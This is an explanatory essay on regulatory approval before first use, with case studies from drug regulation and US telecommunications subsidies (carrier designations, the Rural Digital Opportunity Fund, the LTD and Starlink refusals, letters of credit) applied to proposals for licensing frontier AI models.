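# Approving AI systems before anyone uses them: conditional licences, telecommunications precedents and frontier models

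## What approval before first use means

Under approval regulation, a product cannot be used, or an operator cannot start operating, until a regulator approves it. In the United States, new medicines and new types of aircraft reach the public this way. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes extending the method to the most capable AI systems, describes it as a system in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval, which the regulator grants on the basis of experiments that demonstrate safety. In most trades, a business can open without such approval, and the authorities step in if something goes wrong.

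American drug law once worked that way too. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the remaining stock. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug until amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

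A regulator that requires approval before first use must judge an operator or product that has no users, and therefore no record of complaints, accidents or audits. The Mackinac Center, an American think tank, describes an older distinction, due to Wolfson and colleagues, between regulating outputs and regulating inputs. Regulating outputs means monitoring how practitioners perform and forcing out those who fall below the standard, while regulating inputs means deciding who may enter a field based on things like training and education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of the problem of judging without a record, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before strong evidence exists may write useless rules, and those who wait may allow serious harm.

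### Five instruments

Public bodies have five main instruments for dealing with newcomers. It is more useful to distinguish them by what each lets the regulator stop than by name. Reference for Business' *Licensing and Certification* notes that people sometimes use "licensing", "certification" and "registration" interchangeably.

Notification is the weakest form of entry control. A company that wants to sell household broadband in a European Union country may have to tell the national regulator that it intends to start, and supply the minimal details needed for a list of providers. The part of the EU's telecommunications directive headed *Framework (General Rules for the Organisation of the Sector)* bars the member state from making the company wait for an explicit decision. The regulator learns which companies to supervise but cannot block or delay their entry to the market, unless they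 also need a scarce resource such as radio spectrum.

The next instrument is registration. The owner of a sandwich shop in England, for example, must register with the local authority at least 28 days before trading. Registration is free and the authority cannot refuse it, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Register a food business*. The owner does not have to wait for an inspection before opening, as Rugby Borough Council's *How to register your food business* explains. Trading without registration is an offence that can bring a fine or up to two years in prison, according to Blaby District Council's *Register a Food Business*. The council can therefore act against a shop that fails to register, but it cannot use registration to stop a shop from opening because it has doubts about the kitchen. Registration differs little from notification, since the EU notification also feeds a register,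 but the food rules add a waiting period.

Eligibility designation controls access to a benefit without restricting the activity. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of some American occupations that anyone may practise, but in which a state reviews credentials and gives a designation that can allow practitioners to be paid by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A practitioner without the designation can still treat patients who pay for themselves. A telephone carrier's designation as eligible for subsidy works the same way.

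Certification is a finding that a person or product meets stated requirements. In the form the National Governors Association describes, it restricts who may use a title, not who may do the work. If a state certifies interior designers, for example, anyone may still furnish a client's living room, but only those who passed the review may use the reserved title. Product certificates cause more confusion, because a separate law often forbids selling the product without one. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new type of plane before it can sell that plane, so the certificate is as much a barrier as any licence.

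A licence is permission for the activity itself. Doctors, nurses and lawyers break the law if they practise without one. The authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Of the five instruments, only the licence and the compulsory certificate amount to approval regulation. The same trade can be subject to both light and heavy instruments. Most British food businesses only register, but Rugby Borough Council lists certain producers of dairy, meat, fish and egg products separately as approved premises.

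### Conditions before and after approval

Approvals usually come with conditions. The applicant must meet prior conditions before the approval takes effect. An aircraft maker, for instance, tests prototypes on the ground and in the air until the FAA has verified that the design complies. Continuing conditions apply afterwards, and a holder who breaches them can lose all or part of the approval. Lawyers call these two kinds conditions precedent and conditions subsequent. An approval that depends on either kind is a conditional approval.

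A prior condition needs little enforcement, because the applicant gets no approval until it complies. A continuing condition is only as strong as the regulator's ability to discover a breach and act on it, and acting can be painful once a million customers depend on the operator. Regulators still need continuing conditions, because tests before approval miss some risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) point out in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that even after extensive testing, doctors and regulators often learn about a drug's risks only once it is on the market.

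Under the AI scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need authorisation before training a large model, and would then have to pass tests against an agreed list of requirements before releasing it. The approval would come with a document setting the lawful conditions of use and the safety and security measures the developer had to maintain afterwards.

### What can stand in for a record

Where no record exists, regulators rely on five substitutes, often several at once:

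- A credible promise commits the applicant to a standard of conduct and gives it something to lose, such as its licence or a lawsuit, if it breaks its word.
- A plan with milestones sets out dated steps, so that the regulator can compare progress with the plan before there are any customers to ask.
- A financial guarantee, such as a bank letter of credit, is money that the regulator can draw on if the operator fails.
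- A test of the product replaces experience in use with experiments under conditions that the regulator has accepted.
- Limited first exposure lets a small number of people, or a few places, use the product before everyone else does.

A promise, a plan and a guarantee are evidence of whether the operator intends to perform, knows how to, and can pay if it does not. A test is evidence about the product. Limited exposure is the only one of the five that begins to create the missing record, which is why drug regulation relies on it so heavily. A clinical trial is both a test and a limited exposure, and thousands of patients may take a drug during the trial before the public can buy it. A financial guarantee pays for failure but is not evidence of safety, so it suits harms that money can repair, such as a half-built network, much better than it suits deaths.

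### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever evidence it uses, a regulator can approve something harmful or refuse something beneficial. The only sure way to avoid one of these errors is to refuse everything or approve everything, so any workable rule will produce some of both. Suppose a product has probability *p* of being harmful, would cause a loss *H* if it is, and would bring a benefit *B* if it is not. A regulator who weighs losses and benefits equally should approve it when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*. With a one-in-ten chance of harm, that means approving the product if the possible loss is less than nine times the possible benefit. A regulator who counts losses double would approve it only if the loss is less than four and a half times the benefit.

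Critics of the FDA say that it does something like this double counting because one kind of error is more visible to the public than the other. People injured by an approved drug can be identified, while people who would have recovered with a drug that the agency refused mostly never learn that it could have helped them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, makes this point in a table of the two errors. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, adds that manufacturers seldom protest at a delay, for fear of antagonising the agency or alarming investors. Both sources advocate looser rules, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser, writing in an academic law journal, also conclude that the FDA gives too much weight to errors of commission relative to errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse. This evidence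 concerns one agency and one kind of product, and a regulator under heavy commercial or political pressure to approve could well lean the other way.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* also describes wrongful approval as self-correcting and wrongful refusal as not. This is partly right, because evidence of harm accumulates once a drug is on sale, while nobody gathers evidence about the benefits of a drug that nobody takes. But correcting a wrongful approval requires taking the product back, which is impossible for some AI releases. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the sulfanilamide, and they could do so because it was in bottles they could find.

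### Frontier models, deployment and open weights

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as an answer. It has usually learned to do this from large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. The United States has set up a review of some frontier models under Executive Order 14409, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the country has excluded mandatory licensing or preclearance for new ones.

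A new frontier model has no record, and any record its developer has with earlier models is only a limited guide. *Certified Safe* points to "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, but acknowledges a dispute over whether the jumps are real or come from the way researchers measure them. People also put general-purpose models to uses that the developers never listed, whereas a drug company applies for approval to treat a particular disease. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names uncertainty about the downstream effects of these uses as one reason release decisions are hard.

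Deployment is the step at which a developer makes a model available to people outside the company. What its own staff and systems do with the model is internal use. Some writers prefer "internal deployment", and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that many existing definitions of "deploy" are broad enough to cover it. The distinction decides what "before first use" means, because a company may work with a model for months before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that such models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, including in some cases the ability to change code or launch the training of other models. They trace the gaps in current rules to an assumption from product law, that obligations begin when a product enters the market. Under one bill in the US Congress, by their reading,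 the government could enforce the rules only after outside release. The omission has grown more serious, since developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Many developers keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet, so the developer can refuse a user, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone with suitable computers can run and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, reuse or modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, credit open weights with benefits including independent audits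 and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own premises. They also call the decision to publish one-directional, because a developer who keeps weights private can still release them later but cannot take them back after that. Users can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

Once a model's weights are public, continuing conditions on its approval lose most of their effect. The regulator could still punish the developer or block its next release, but withdrawing the approval would not bring back the copies already released. The regulator would therefore have to rely almost entirely on what the applicant shows beforehand. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want the capability levels that trigger extra precautions to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

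AI approval could attach to a developer, as a medical licence does to a doctor, to a model, as an aircraft certificate does to a design, or to a particular use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for rules on the developer, partly because a model that keeps changing is a poor unit to regulate. *Certified Safe* proposes approving each model, which also requires the regulator to decide when approval is needed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval before training, before the release of weights and before access through an online interface. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) instead proposes assessing a system for one deployment in one jurisdiction, so the same system might be approved as an office assistant but rejected as an adviser in a hospital.

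## How a carrier qualifies for subsidy before it has customers

In remote parts of the United States, a telephone line can cost far more to provide than the customer would pay for it. Federal universal service subsidies cover part of the difference, and also fund discounts for people on low incomes through a programme called Lifeline. Only a company designated as an eligible telecommunications carrier (ETC) may receive these subsidies, though a company can sell telephone service without the designation.

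Section 214(e) of the Communications Act sets out what an eligible telecommunications carrier (ETC) must do in return for subsidy. Congress added the section in 1996, when it opened local telephone monopolies to competition. The carrier must offer the supported services throughout its designated area, over its own network, alone or combined with lines it resells from another carrier. It must also advertise the services and their prices in media of general distribution. In the late 1990s the supported services included voice calls, a certain amount of local calling, emergency calls and directory assistance.

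State utility commissions make most designations. In most areas they must designate additional carriers that meet the requirements, but in the territory of a rural telephone company they must first find that another designation is in the public interest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, decides when a state commission has no jurisdiction over the carrier. In October 2001, for example, the FCC designated Western Wireless, a mobile telephone company, for the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota.

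### A refusal in South Dakota

By then Western Wireless had spent three years seeking the same status from the state. Its subsidiary GCC License Corporation had applied on 25 August 1998 to serve every county in South Dakota. GCC's mobile network already covered 98% of the state, but it proposed to serve subsidised homes with fixed wireless, in which a unit at the house connects by radio to a nearby tower and works like an ordinary telephone line. It had no fixed wireless customers in the state.

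The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission voted unanimously to refuse eligible telecommunications carrier (ETC) status. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* of May 1999, the commission interpreted section 214(e) to mean that a carrier must be offering or providing the services throughout the area before it can become an ETC. It wrote that it could not grant the status "based on intentions to serve".

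The commissioners also had practical reasons to be cautious. GCC admitted that it could not reach every location in the state. In Nevada, where it had already tried fixed wireless, it had needed an extra tower because the original system had problems with blocked calls. At the same hearing, GCC said both that it could not set a price until it knew what subsidy it would get and that it would match the existing telephone company's price. The commissioners concluded that it had no clear financial plan. They reasoned that if GCC were already serving customers across the state, they would know whether the service had problems and whether it reached everyone.

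But the state would not grant access to the subsidy until GCC had built, and GCC's figures show why it would not build without knowing whether it would get the money. A new tower cost about $200,000 on average, and the unit at each house another $300 to $400. If a tower served 100 homes at $15 a month, a price GCC mentioned at the hearing, the revenue would take more than eleven years to cover the tower alone.

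### The FCC's test of capability and commitment

Western Wireless asked the FCC to override the state. The FCC majority rejected the service-first rule in *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2000), a declaratory ruling adopted on 11 July and released on 10 August. A state court had already reversed the state commission in March, so the FCC offered its reading as guidance and put Western Wireless's request on hold pending a further appeal.

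The majority treated the rule as a barrier to entry, which the 1996 law forbids states to erect. An established company that receives support can charge a subsidised price, and no competitor could reasonably be expected to enter without knowing whether it would receive support too. Without knowing that, it might not be able to raise finance. The FCC judged the rule by its effect, although South Dakota had argued that it was neutral because it applied to everyone. An established company already had service, so it already met the requirement.

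Established companies have places in their territory with no lines, and they extend the network when someone there asks for a telephone. The FCC held that a newcomer should have the same reasonable opportunity after designation. North Dakota's commission had already observed that requiring 100% coverage might force it to withdraw established companies' designations.

In place of prior service, the FCC asked for a reasonable demonstration of the carrier's "capability and commitment" to provide universal service. It listed four ways of making one, and left room for others:

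- a description of the proposed technology, with supporting documents;
- evidence of other telecommunications services that the carrier already provides in the state;
- a description of its agreements to connect with other carriers' networks or resell their services;
- a sworn affidavit from a representative that the carrier will meet its obligation to offer and advertise the supported services.

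The applicant had to give more than "a vague assertion of intent", and to show both ability and willingness.

Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth dissented. He pointed out that in the non-rural parts of South Dakota the established company received no federal support for its lines, so a newcomer without ETC status suffered no disadvantage there. In rural areas, where some companies did receive support, the state could still refuse a second designation on public interest grounds. He also feared that accepting a readiness to serve would turn the statute into a self-certification scheme. His point about non-rural areas is good, and the majority did not answer it, but it does not affect the argument about places where the established company was subsidised.

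The South Dakota Independent Telephone Coalition (2001), which represented rural companies, challenged the ruling in court and asked whether the FCC had ignored an exception for rural markets. That exception lets a state require a carrier entering a rural company's territory to meet the ETC requirements, but it does not settle the main dispute, which is whether those requirements include service before designation.

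### The South Dakota Supreme Court

The state's highest court decided the original dispute on 14 March 2001, unanimously upholding the reversal of the commission's decision. Section 214(e) says a carrier must "offer" the services, which could be a condition of designation or a duty that follows it. In *The Filing by GCC License Corp*, Konenkamp (2001) conceded for the court that both readings seemed reasonable. The court chose the second because requiring carriers to provide service before designation would make newcomers invest heavily before they knew whether they were eligible, and so protect the monopolies that Congress wanted to end.

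The South Dakota court did not consider itself bound by the FCC's ruling and noticed a mistake in it. The state had required carriers to be offering *or* providing service, but the FCC wrote as though they could comply only by actually providing it. The judges still gave weight to the FCC's interpretation under the doctrine that courts should defer to a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, but the judges had already reached the same answer as the FCC from the purpose of the Act.

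The court found that GCC had shown the intent and ability to serve, and could meet the requirements within a reasonable time. Its inability to serve everyone immediately was not a reason to refuse it. The state still had to decide whether having a second carrier in rural areas would be in the public interest.

### A designation with conditions

On 18 October 2001, in a second set of findings, the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission concluded that GCC's larger local calling area would benefit customers, and that the rural companies had not shown that competition would stop them from serving their own customers. It rejected, for lack of evidence, GCC's claim that it would bring telephones to people who had none. It found designation to be in the public interest "upon GCC's compliance" with a set of conditions.

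GCC had to file the contract it would offer customers. The contract had to comply with the state's rules on service quality and include notice that the commission might hear customers' disputes and that people on low incomes could apply for help. GCC also had to file an advertising plan and a list of its local calling areas, and notify the commission when and where it began the service.

These conditions required GCC to file documents. The courts had ruled that the commission could not require a carrier to provide service before it qualified, but it could still make GCC turn a general commitment into terms that officials and customers could check. The commission found at least one error in the papers filed by the company, by then called WWC License. The Lifeline form listed the wrong eligibility criteria, and the commission sent it back for revision.

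The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission issued the final designation in January 2003, more than four years after the application. Its *Order Designating Western Wireless as an ETC* covered the territories of 26 rural telephone companies. The litigation accounted for much of those four years, but the company also took ten months after the conditional order to file its first compliance papers.

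### What an applicant must show now

The FCC wrote its own application requirements into section 54.202 of its rules in 2005, as the Code of Federal Regulations records. They govern applications to the FCC, while state commissions can set requirements of their own if these are competitively neutral and not so onerous that they keep newcomers out. In its present form, the section requires an applicant to:

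- certify that it will comply with the service requirements attached to the support it receives;
- submit a five-year plan of improvements to its network, with estimates of the area and population that will benefit, unless it wants only Lifeline support;
- show that it can keep operating in an emergency, with back-up power, ways to route traffic around damage and the capacity to handle surges in calls;
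- show that it will meet standards of consumer protection and service quality, for which a wireless company can commit itself to an industry code;
- if it wants only Lifeline support, show that it is financially and technically capable of providing the service, and describe its plans, including the speeds, data allowances and prices of any broadband.

The FCC must then find that the designation is in the public interest. An applicant that wants to serve tribal land must send a copy of its petition to the tribal government when it files. None of these items requires an existing customer. The list requires more detail than the 2000 ruling did about the future network and what happens when it fails.

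Section 54.201 repeats the duties of designated carriers to offer and advertise service throughout the area, but exempts some larger carriers in certain census blocks. Section 54.314 also requires an annual certification that carriers have used, and will use, support for high-cost areas only for the facilities and services it is meant for. Under a 2024 rule change, the FCC cuts support in the month after the fund's administrator sends notice that a certification is late, or as soon as feasible after that. Previously, the FCC did not cut support until the following January. The earlier cut gives carriers more reason to file on time, though a certification filed on time can still be false.

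### Nine designations revoked in 2017

In 2016 the FCC extended Lifeline to broadband and created a new kind of ETC, the Lifeline Broadband Provider, which the FCC, rather than the states, would designate. One of the first four companies was approved only ten days after applying, according to *First Group of Lifeline Broadband Providers Designated by the FCC* (2016), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

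According to the FCC's *Telecommunications Carriers Eligible for Universal Service Support* (2017), the agency's Wireline Competition Bureau conditionally designated four companies on 1 December 2016 and five more on 18 January 2017. On 3 February it revoked all nine designations and returned the applications to its list of pending cases.

The bureau objected to the way the FCC had approved the nine companies. Two were designated before the public comment period ended, and several had not shown that they had notified tribal governments. The bureau did not find that any of the nine had defrauded Lifeline or broken a condition of its designation, but it wanted time to consider stronger protection against fraud across the programme. Another Lifeline company, Total Call Mobile, had recently admitted claiming money for duplicate and ineligible customers and paid a $30 million settlement.

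As part of its argument for revocation, the bureau reasoned that a premature designation does more harm the longer it lasts, because the carrier signs up more low-income customers who must find another provider if the designation ends. The bureau believed that eight of the nine carriers had not yet begun to offer discounted broadband under their designations.

The ninth company, Boomerang Wireless, already had customers. According to a second order under the same title, it claimed that ending its designation would affect 17,538 of them. The FCC postponed the end of the designation from 4 April to 5 June 2017, which gave customers time to move their discount to another company. Those who stayed would pay up to $9.25 more a month. Boomerang wanted to keep its designation until regulators had decided its new applications, but the bureau refused.

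Businesses, as well as customers, could rely on an approval. In her *Statement of Commissioner Clyburn on Reversing Lifeline Designations*, Mignon Clyburn objected that the decision undermined businesses that had begun to depend on their new status. Ajit Pai, then FCC chairman, replied to critics in Congress that the order affected fewer than 1% of Lifeline carriers, and that the FCC might lack the legal authority to designate them at all. For most of the nine, revocation before launch spared the public a disruption. But it also recreated the problem the FCC had described in 2000, because a company cannot easily finance a network when its approval may be revoked within weeks.

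### What the promise is worth

In an affidavit, a named representative swears that the carrier is willing to serve, but this is weak evidence that a radio signal will reach a particular farmhouse. Agreements with other networks are better evidence of capability, because another company has agreed to provide something the applicant needs. Existing service in the state is better still, though South Dakota's commissioners had reason to doubt how much they could learn about a fixed network from GCC's mobile one. Because the FCC joined its four kinds of evidence with "or", a carrier could argue that an affidavit alone was enough. But the carrier had to demonstrate ability as well as willingness, which suggests otherwise.

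The FCC could accept this evidence because designation alone does not release any money. A carrier receives support only when it provides the services to customers, and a state can revoke its designation if it fails to comply. A carrier can also give up its status where another ETC serves the area, but it must give notice so that the remaining carriers can prepare to serve its customers. If a new carrier never builds its network, the established company usually still serves the area. There might be no such fallback if a developer releases a dangerous AI model.

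Payment by results protects the fund only if the results are real. Total Call Mobile collected subsidies for customers who did not qualify. Pai reported that wireless resellers had overridden Lifeline's checks on customers almost 4.3 million times between October 2014 and June 2016. Not every override was necessarily fraudulent, but a regulator cannot rely on a check that the company being paid can override. The risk is different when a carrier needs large payments while it is still building. For the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, the FCC required a bank's guarantee as well as the carrier's promise.

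## Provisional subsidy awards and financial guarantees

The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund pays companies to bring fast broadband to rural homes and businesses that lack it. The FCC set it up in 2020 with a planned budget of $20.4 billion. According to *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*, a guide from the fund's administrator, USAC, monthly payments begin shortly after the FCC authorises a carrier and run for ten years. A carrier can therefore collect support for years before it finishes its network. To limit the risk this creates, the FCC checked companies twice, lightly before they bid and thoroughly after they won.

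### From a short application to a provisional win

LTD Broadband, a small provider in the Midwest, had about 15,000 customers in early 2020. Like every other bidder, it first filed a short application that gave basic information about its ownership and certified that it was qualified. Bidders named the states where they intended to bid, but not how many homes they hoped to serve. According to the FCC's *Order on Review* (2023), a later decision about another bidder, the agency asked for so little because companies did not yet know which areas they would win, and detailed plans for every possible area would have burdened both them and the agency's staff. LTD passed this first check, which every company had to pass before it could bid.

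In a reverse auction, bidders compete to accept the lowest subsidy. The FCC lowered the subsidy on offer each round and favoured faster services with less delay. SpaceX, which owns the Starlink satellite service, bid in the first round for almost $16 billion to serve 2.6 million locations. It ended up with $885.5 million for 642,925 locations.

On 7 December 2020 the FCC announced that 180 bidders had won support to serve more than 5.2 million homes and businesses, almost 99% of those available. The awards totalled $9.2 billion over ten years, out of a possible $16 billion. LTD won the most, nearly $1.3 billion to serve more than half a million locations in 15 states, which was over 30 times as many locations as it had customers.

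### The long application

LTD's win was provisional. To turn it into money, the company had to file a long application by 29 January 2021. The D.C. Circuit's *LTD Broadband, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court that later heard LTD's case, lists what an applicant had to supply:

- detailed information about who owned it;
- a technical description of the network, with a diagram certified by a professional engineer;
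- an explanation of how it would pay for construction, with projections showing that it could service its debts;
- audited accounts for the previous year;
- a letter from a bank committing itself to issue a letter of credit;
- proof of its ETC designation in every state where it had won.

Staff then decided whether the applicant was "reasonably capable" of meeting its obligations in the areas it had won. They could ask for anything else they needed.

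ETC designation had its own deadline, 7 June 2021. The FCC waived it for companies that had tried in good faith to meet it. Monster Broadband, for example, received a waiver in Tennessee because its lawyer had falsely assured it that he had applied there. LTD also asked for more time in several states, but the FCC refused in six.

An applicant that withdrew or failed the review defaulted on its bid, received no support for the area and faced a fine. The FCC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Support for 80 Winning Bids* (2022) gives a base fine of $3,000 for each census block group, a small area used in the national census, capped at 15% of the support in the bid. For a $100,000 bid covering ten block groups, the cap reduces the base fine from $30,000 to $15,000. The agency could then raise or lower the fine.

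### Authorisation and building milestones

Applicants that passed had ten business days to supply a letter of credit for each state. The FCC then authorised them, and payments began. According to an FCC letter to Congress, 379 carriers qualified at this second stage.

An authorised carrier must offer service to 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of its locations by set dates. For carriers authorised in 2021, the 80% milestone falls at the end of 2026 and the 100% milestone a year later. Under the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Carriers* (2026), a carrier that misses the last milestone gets another year to catch up. If it is still short, the FCC bills it for the amount it owes, which it must pay within six months. The administrator draws on the letter of credit only if the carrier fails to pay. The FCC also reduces the carrier's remaining support to exclude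 the locations it did not reach. A carrier that finds more homes in its area than the FCC's cost model predicted has two more years to serve the extra ones.

For a carrier authorised in 2021 that stops building, the public may therefore wait until well into 2029 for its money.

### How much of the auction survived

The Benton Institute's *New Dataset Reveals Impact of RDOF Defaults on Each State* (2025), an independent analysis of FCC data, counted defaults on $3.3 billion of the auction's $9.2 billion and 1.9 million of its 5.2 million locations, more than a third of each. Over 95% of the defaults came before the FCC had authorised any funding. Telecompetitor's *RDOF Defaults Keep Coming; “Penny Wise, Pound Foolish”* reports defaults of more than $3.1 billion before authorisation and $112.8 million after it, so the FCC authorised roughly $6 billion.

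A few companies account for most of the loss. Community Networks' *Worries Mount Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Default Money Will Be Wasted* attributes $2.5 billion to LTD, Starlink and Starry. Some other defaults were sensible because the places involved seemed to have broadband already. The FCC wrote to winners about these places in July 2021 and later waived the fines for those who gave up support there.

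More carriers have left since that count. Lumen Technologies withdrew completely in the summer of 2025, giving up more than 77,000 locations in 20 states (Broadband Breakfast, *RDOF Default Leaves Some Rural Areas Without BEAD Path*, 2026). In May 2026, about 37% of locations were in default (Broadband Breakfast, *MSEC Communications Withdraws From RDOF Broadband Program*, 2026). In October, the owner of the cable company Cox told regulators that it was withdrawing Cox from an award covering 8,212 locations.

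### Two refusals in August 2022

On 10 August 2022 the FCC rejected the long-form applications of LTD and Starlink. LTD had by then defaulted on its bids in four states and wanted to build fibre to 475,616 locations in the other 11. Starlink had proposed to serve 642,925 locations in 35 states with download speeds of 100 megabits per second and upload speeds of 20. In a press release, the FCC (2022) called both plans risky and concluded that neither company had shown it could deliver the service it promised. In its formal notice, the FCC mentioned the size of the areas and the companies' inadequate answers to follow-up questions.

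LTD asked the full commission to review the decision, and lost without a recorded dissent. It then argued in court that the rules allowed the FCC to check only that an application was complete and that a bank and an engineer had endorsed it. That would have left the real decision to the bank and the engineer. On 3 June 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, because the FCC would have had no reason to demand audited accounts and funding details if it could not assess them. The judges also rejected LTD's complaint that the FCC had singled it out for scrutiny because of the size of its bids, since the agency had reason to wonder whether a small company could do far more than it had ever done. They also found that the FCC did not have to approve LTD for some areas and refuse it for others, because nothing in the record showed which areas LTD was ready to serve.

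In December 2023 the commissioners voted three to two to uphold the refusal of Starlink's subsidy. The majority relied only on Starlink's technical weaknesses and did not decide whether its finances were also inadequate.

### Did the FCC judge Starlink too early?

The FCC refused Starlink the subsidy more than three years before Starlink would have had to meet its first milestone, serving 40% of its locations by the end of 2025. The FCC based its decision partly on speed tests by the company Ookla, which showed Starlink's US speeds falling between late 2021 and mid-2022, with uploads well below 20 megabits per second.

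The majority said it was predicting whether Starlink would meet the 2025 target, not enforcing the target early, and that the latest measurements were the best evidence available. No other company ran a similar satellite network widely enough in the United States for the FCC to check Starlink's forecasts against it. The forecasts also depended on satellites not yet in orbit. In January 2022 SpaceX had told the FCC it would focus on launching its new satellites with Starship, a rocket that had not yet flown successfully. It announced a return to its older Falcon 9 rocket only after the refusal.

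Brendan Carr, one of the dissenters, replied that the FCC had never before used current speeds to judge whether a winner could meet a target years away. Most other winners had not yet built anything in their areas, so a speed test would have shown zero. He noted that Starlink had grown from 3,007 to 5,420 satellites between the refusal and the review. He also accused the agency of joining a political campaign against Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX. Simington (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, added that Starlink had half a million subscribers in June 2022 and about two million by September 2023. By then, SpaceX had launched more than 1,500 of its new satellites on Falcon 9. He read SpaceX's earlier letters as presenting Starship as an option that was going well, never as something the company needed.

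Carr's comparison with unbuilt fibre networks is a weaker objection than it looks. A regulator can predict the speed of a fibre line nobody has laid, because thousands of similar lines exist. Starlink had a short record and no comparable network to support its forecasts, so its early results mattered a great deal. Its falling speeds as subscribers joined were also what one would expect from a network running short of capacity, and the award would have required it to offer service to hundreds of thousands more homes.

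The dissenters were right that a few quarters of national averages are weak evidence about service in particular rural areas three years later. Starlink's median US download speed rose over the year to the third quarter of 2023, but only to 64.54 megabits per second, well short of 100. The FCC had good reason to doubt Starlink in 2022, but its evidence did not show that Starlink would fail. The published decision redacts parts of the company's plans, so outsiders cannot fully check the FCC's prediction.

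The two sides also disagreed about the cost of a refusal. Carr estimated that fibre to the same places would need about $3 billion in subsidy. The majority was more concerned about spending limited funds on a service that might never reach the required speed. A contract that paid Starlink only for homes where tests confirmed the speed would have protected the money, but it would still have kept other subsidised companies out of those areas until the results came in.

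### How a letter of credit works

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay someone on its customer's behalf. If a carrier owes the fund money and does not repay it, the administrator presents the letter, and the bank must pay even if the carrier disputes the debt. The bank then has to recover the money from the carrier, so it charges a fee and often asks for cash or other assets as security. The FCC also requires a lawyer's opinion that, if the carrier went bankrupt, the court would not treat money paid under the letter as the carrier's property.

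The letter of credit grows as the fund pays out more. Section 54.804 of the FCC's rules sets it at one year's support in the first year, eighteen months' in the second, two years' in the third and three years' in the fourth. The table shows the effect for a carrier awarded $10 million, or $1 million a year, that has not yet proved that it has met any milestone.

| Year | Total paid by end of year | Letter of credit | Amount not covered |
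|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | none |
| 2 | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $3 million | $1 million |

If this carrier had built nothing after three years and had no money left, the bank would pay $2 million and the FCC would have to pursue the carrier for the third million. A carrier that proves it has reached a milestone on time can cut its letter of credit to $1 million, even though the fund has by then paid out more, because part of the network now exists and less public money is at risk. A carrier that misses a milestone must add another year's support to its letter, up to three years' worth.

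Starlink argued that the FCC had ignored how a letter of credit helps show that a winner is financially sound. The commission replied that if the letter settled the matter, it would have had no reason to ask for other financial information. A bank that holds enough security can issue a letter whether or not it expects the network to work. The letter also repays only the fund, not the households that have waited years for broadband.

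### Small companies and looser guarantees

A large company can usually obtain a letter of credit from its regular bank at modest cost, but a small one may have to set aside cash that it needs for construction. Small providers and community groups raised this objection to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a separate federal fund of $42.45 billion that pays for networks through the states. BEAD's original rules required a letter of credit for 25% of the grant, so a company with a $5 million grant needed one for $1.25 million before it started.

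In November 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs BEAD, allowed several alternatives. Credit unions, as well as banks, could issue the letters. A company could instead provide a performance bond for the full amount of the grant, which is an insurer's promise to pay if the work is not done. States could let the guarantee shrink as the company met its milestones. If a state paid only for completed work, at least every six months, the guarantee could start at 10%, or $500,000 in the example. This last change gives up little protection, because a state that pays after the work is done has less money to lose.

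The FCC relaxed its own rules less. It eased the letter-of-credit requirements for some carriers during the pandemic, and in March 2024 it temporarily waived a rule that the issuing bank must have a minimum safety rating. But it would not offer an amnesty to companies that wanted to leave the program as costs rose, according to the Benton Institute's *A Troubled Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Program Comes Due*.

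A financial guarantee can burden even a company that is building what it promised. MSEC Communications, a Texas provider with an award of nearly $4.2 million, had reached more than 92% of its 9,024 locations when it withdrew in May 2026. It said the remaining homes were too expensive to reach, and also mentioned the costs of its letter of credit and performance testing.

### Milestones and bonds for satellites

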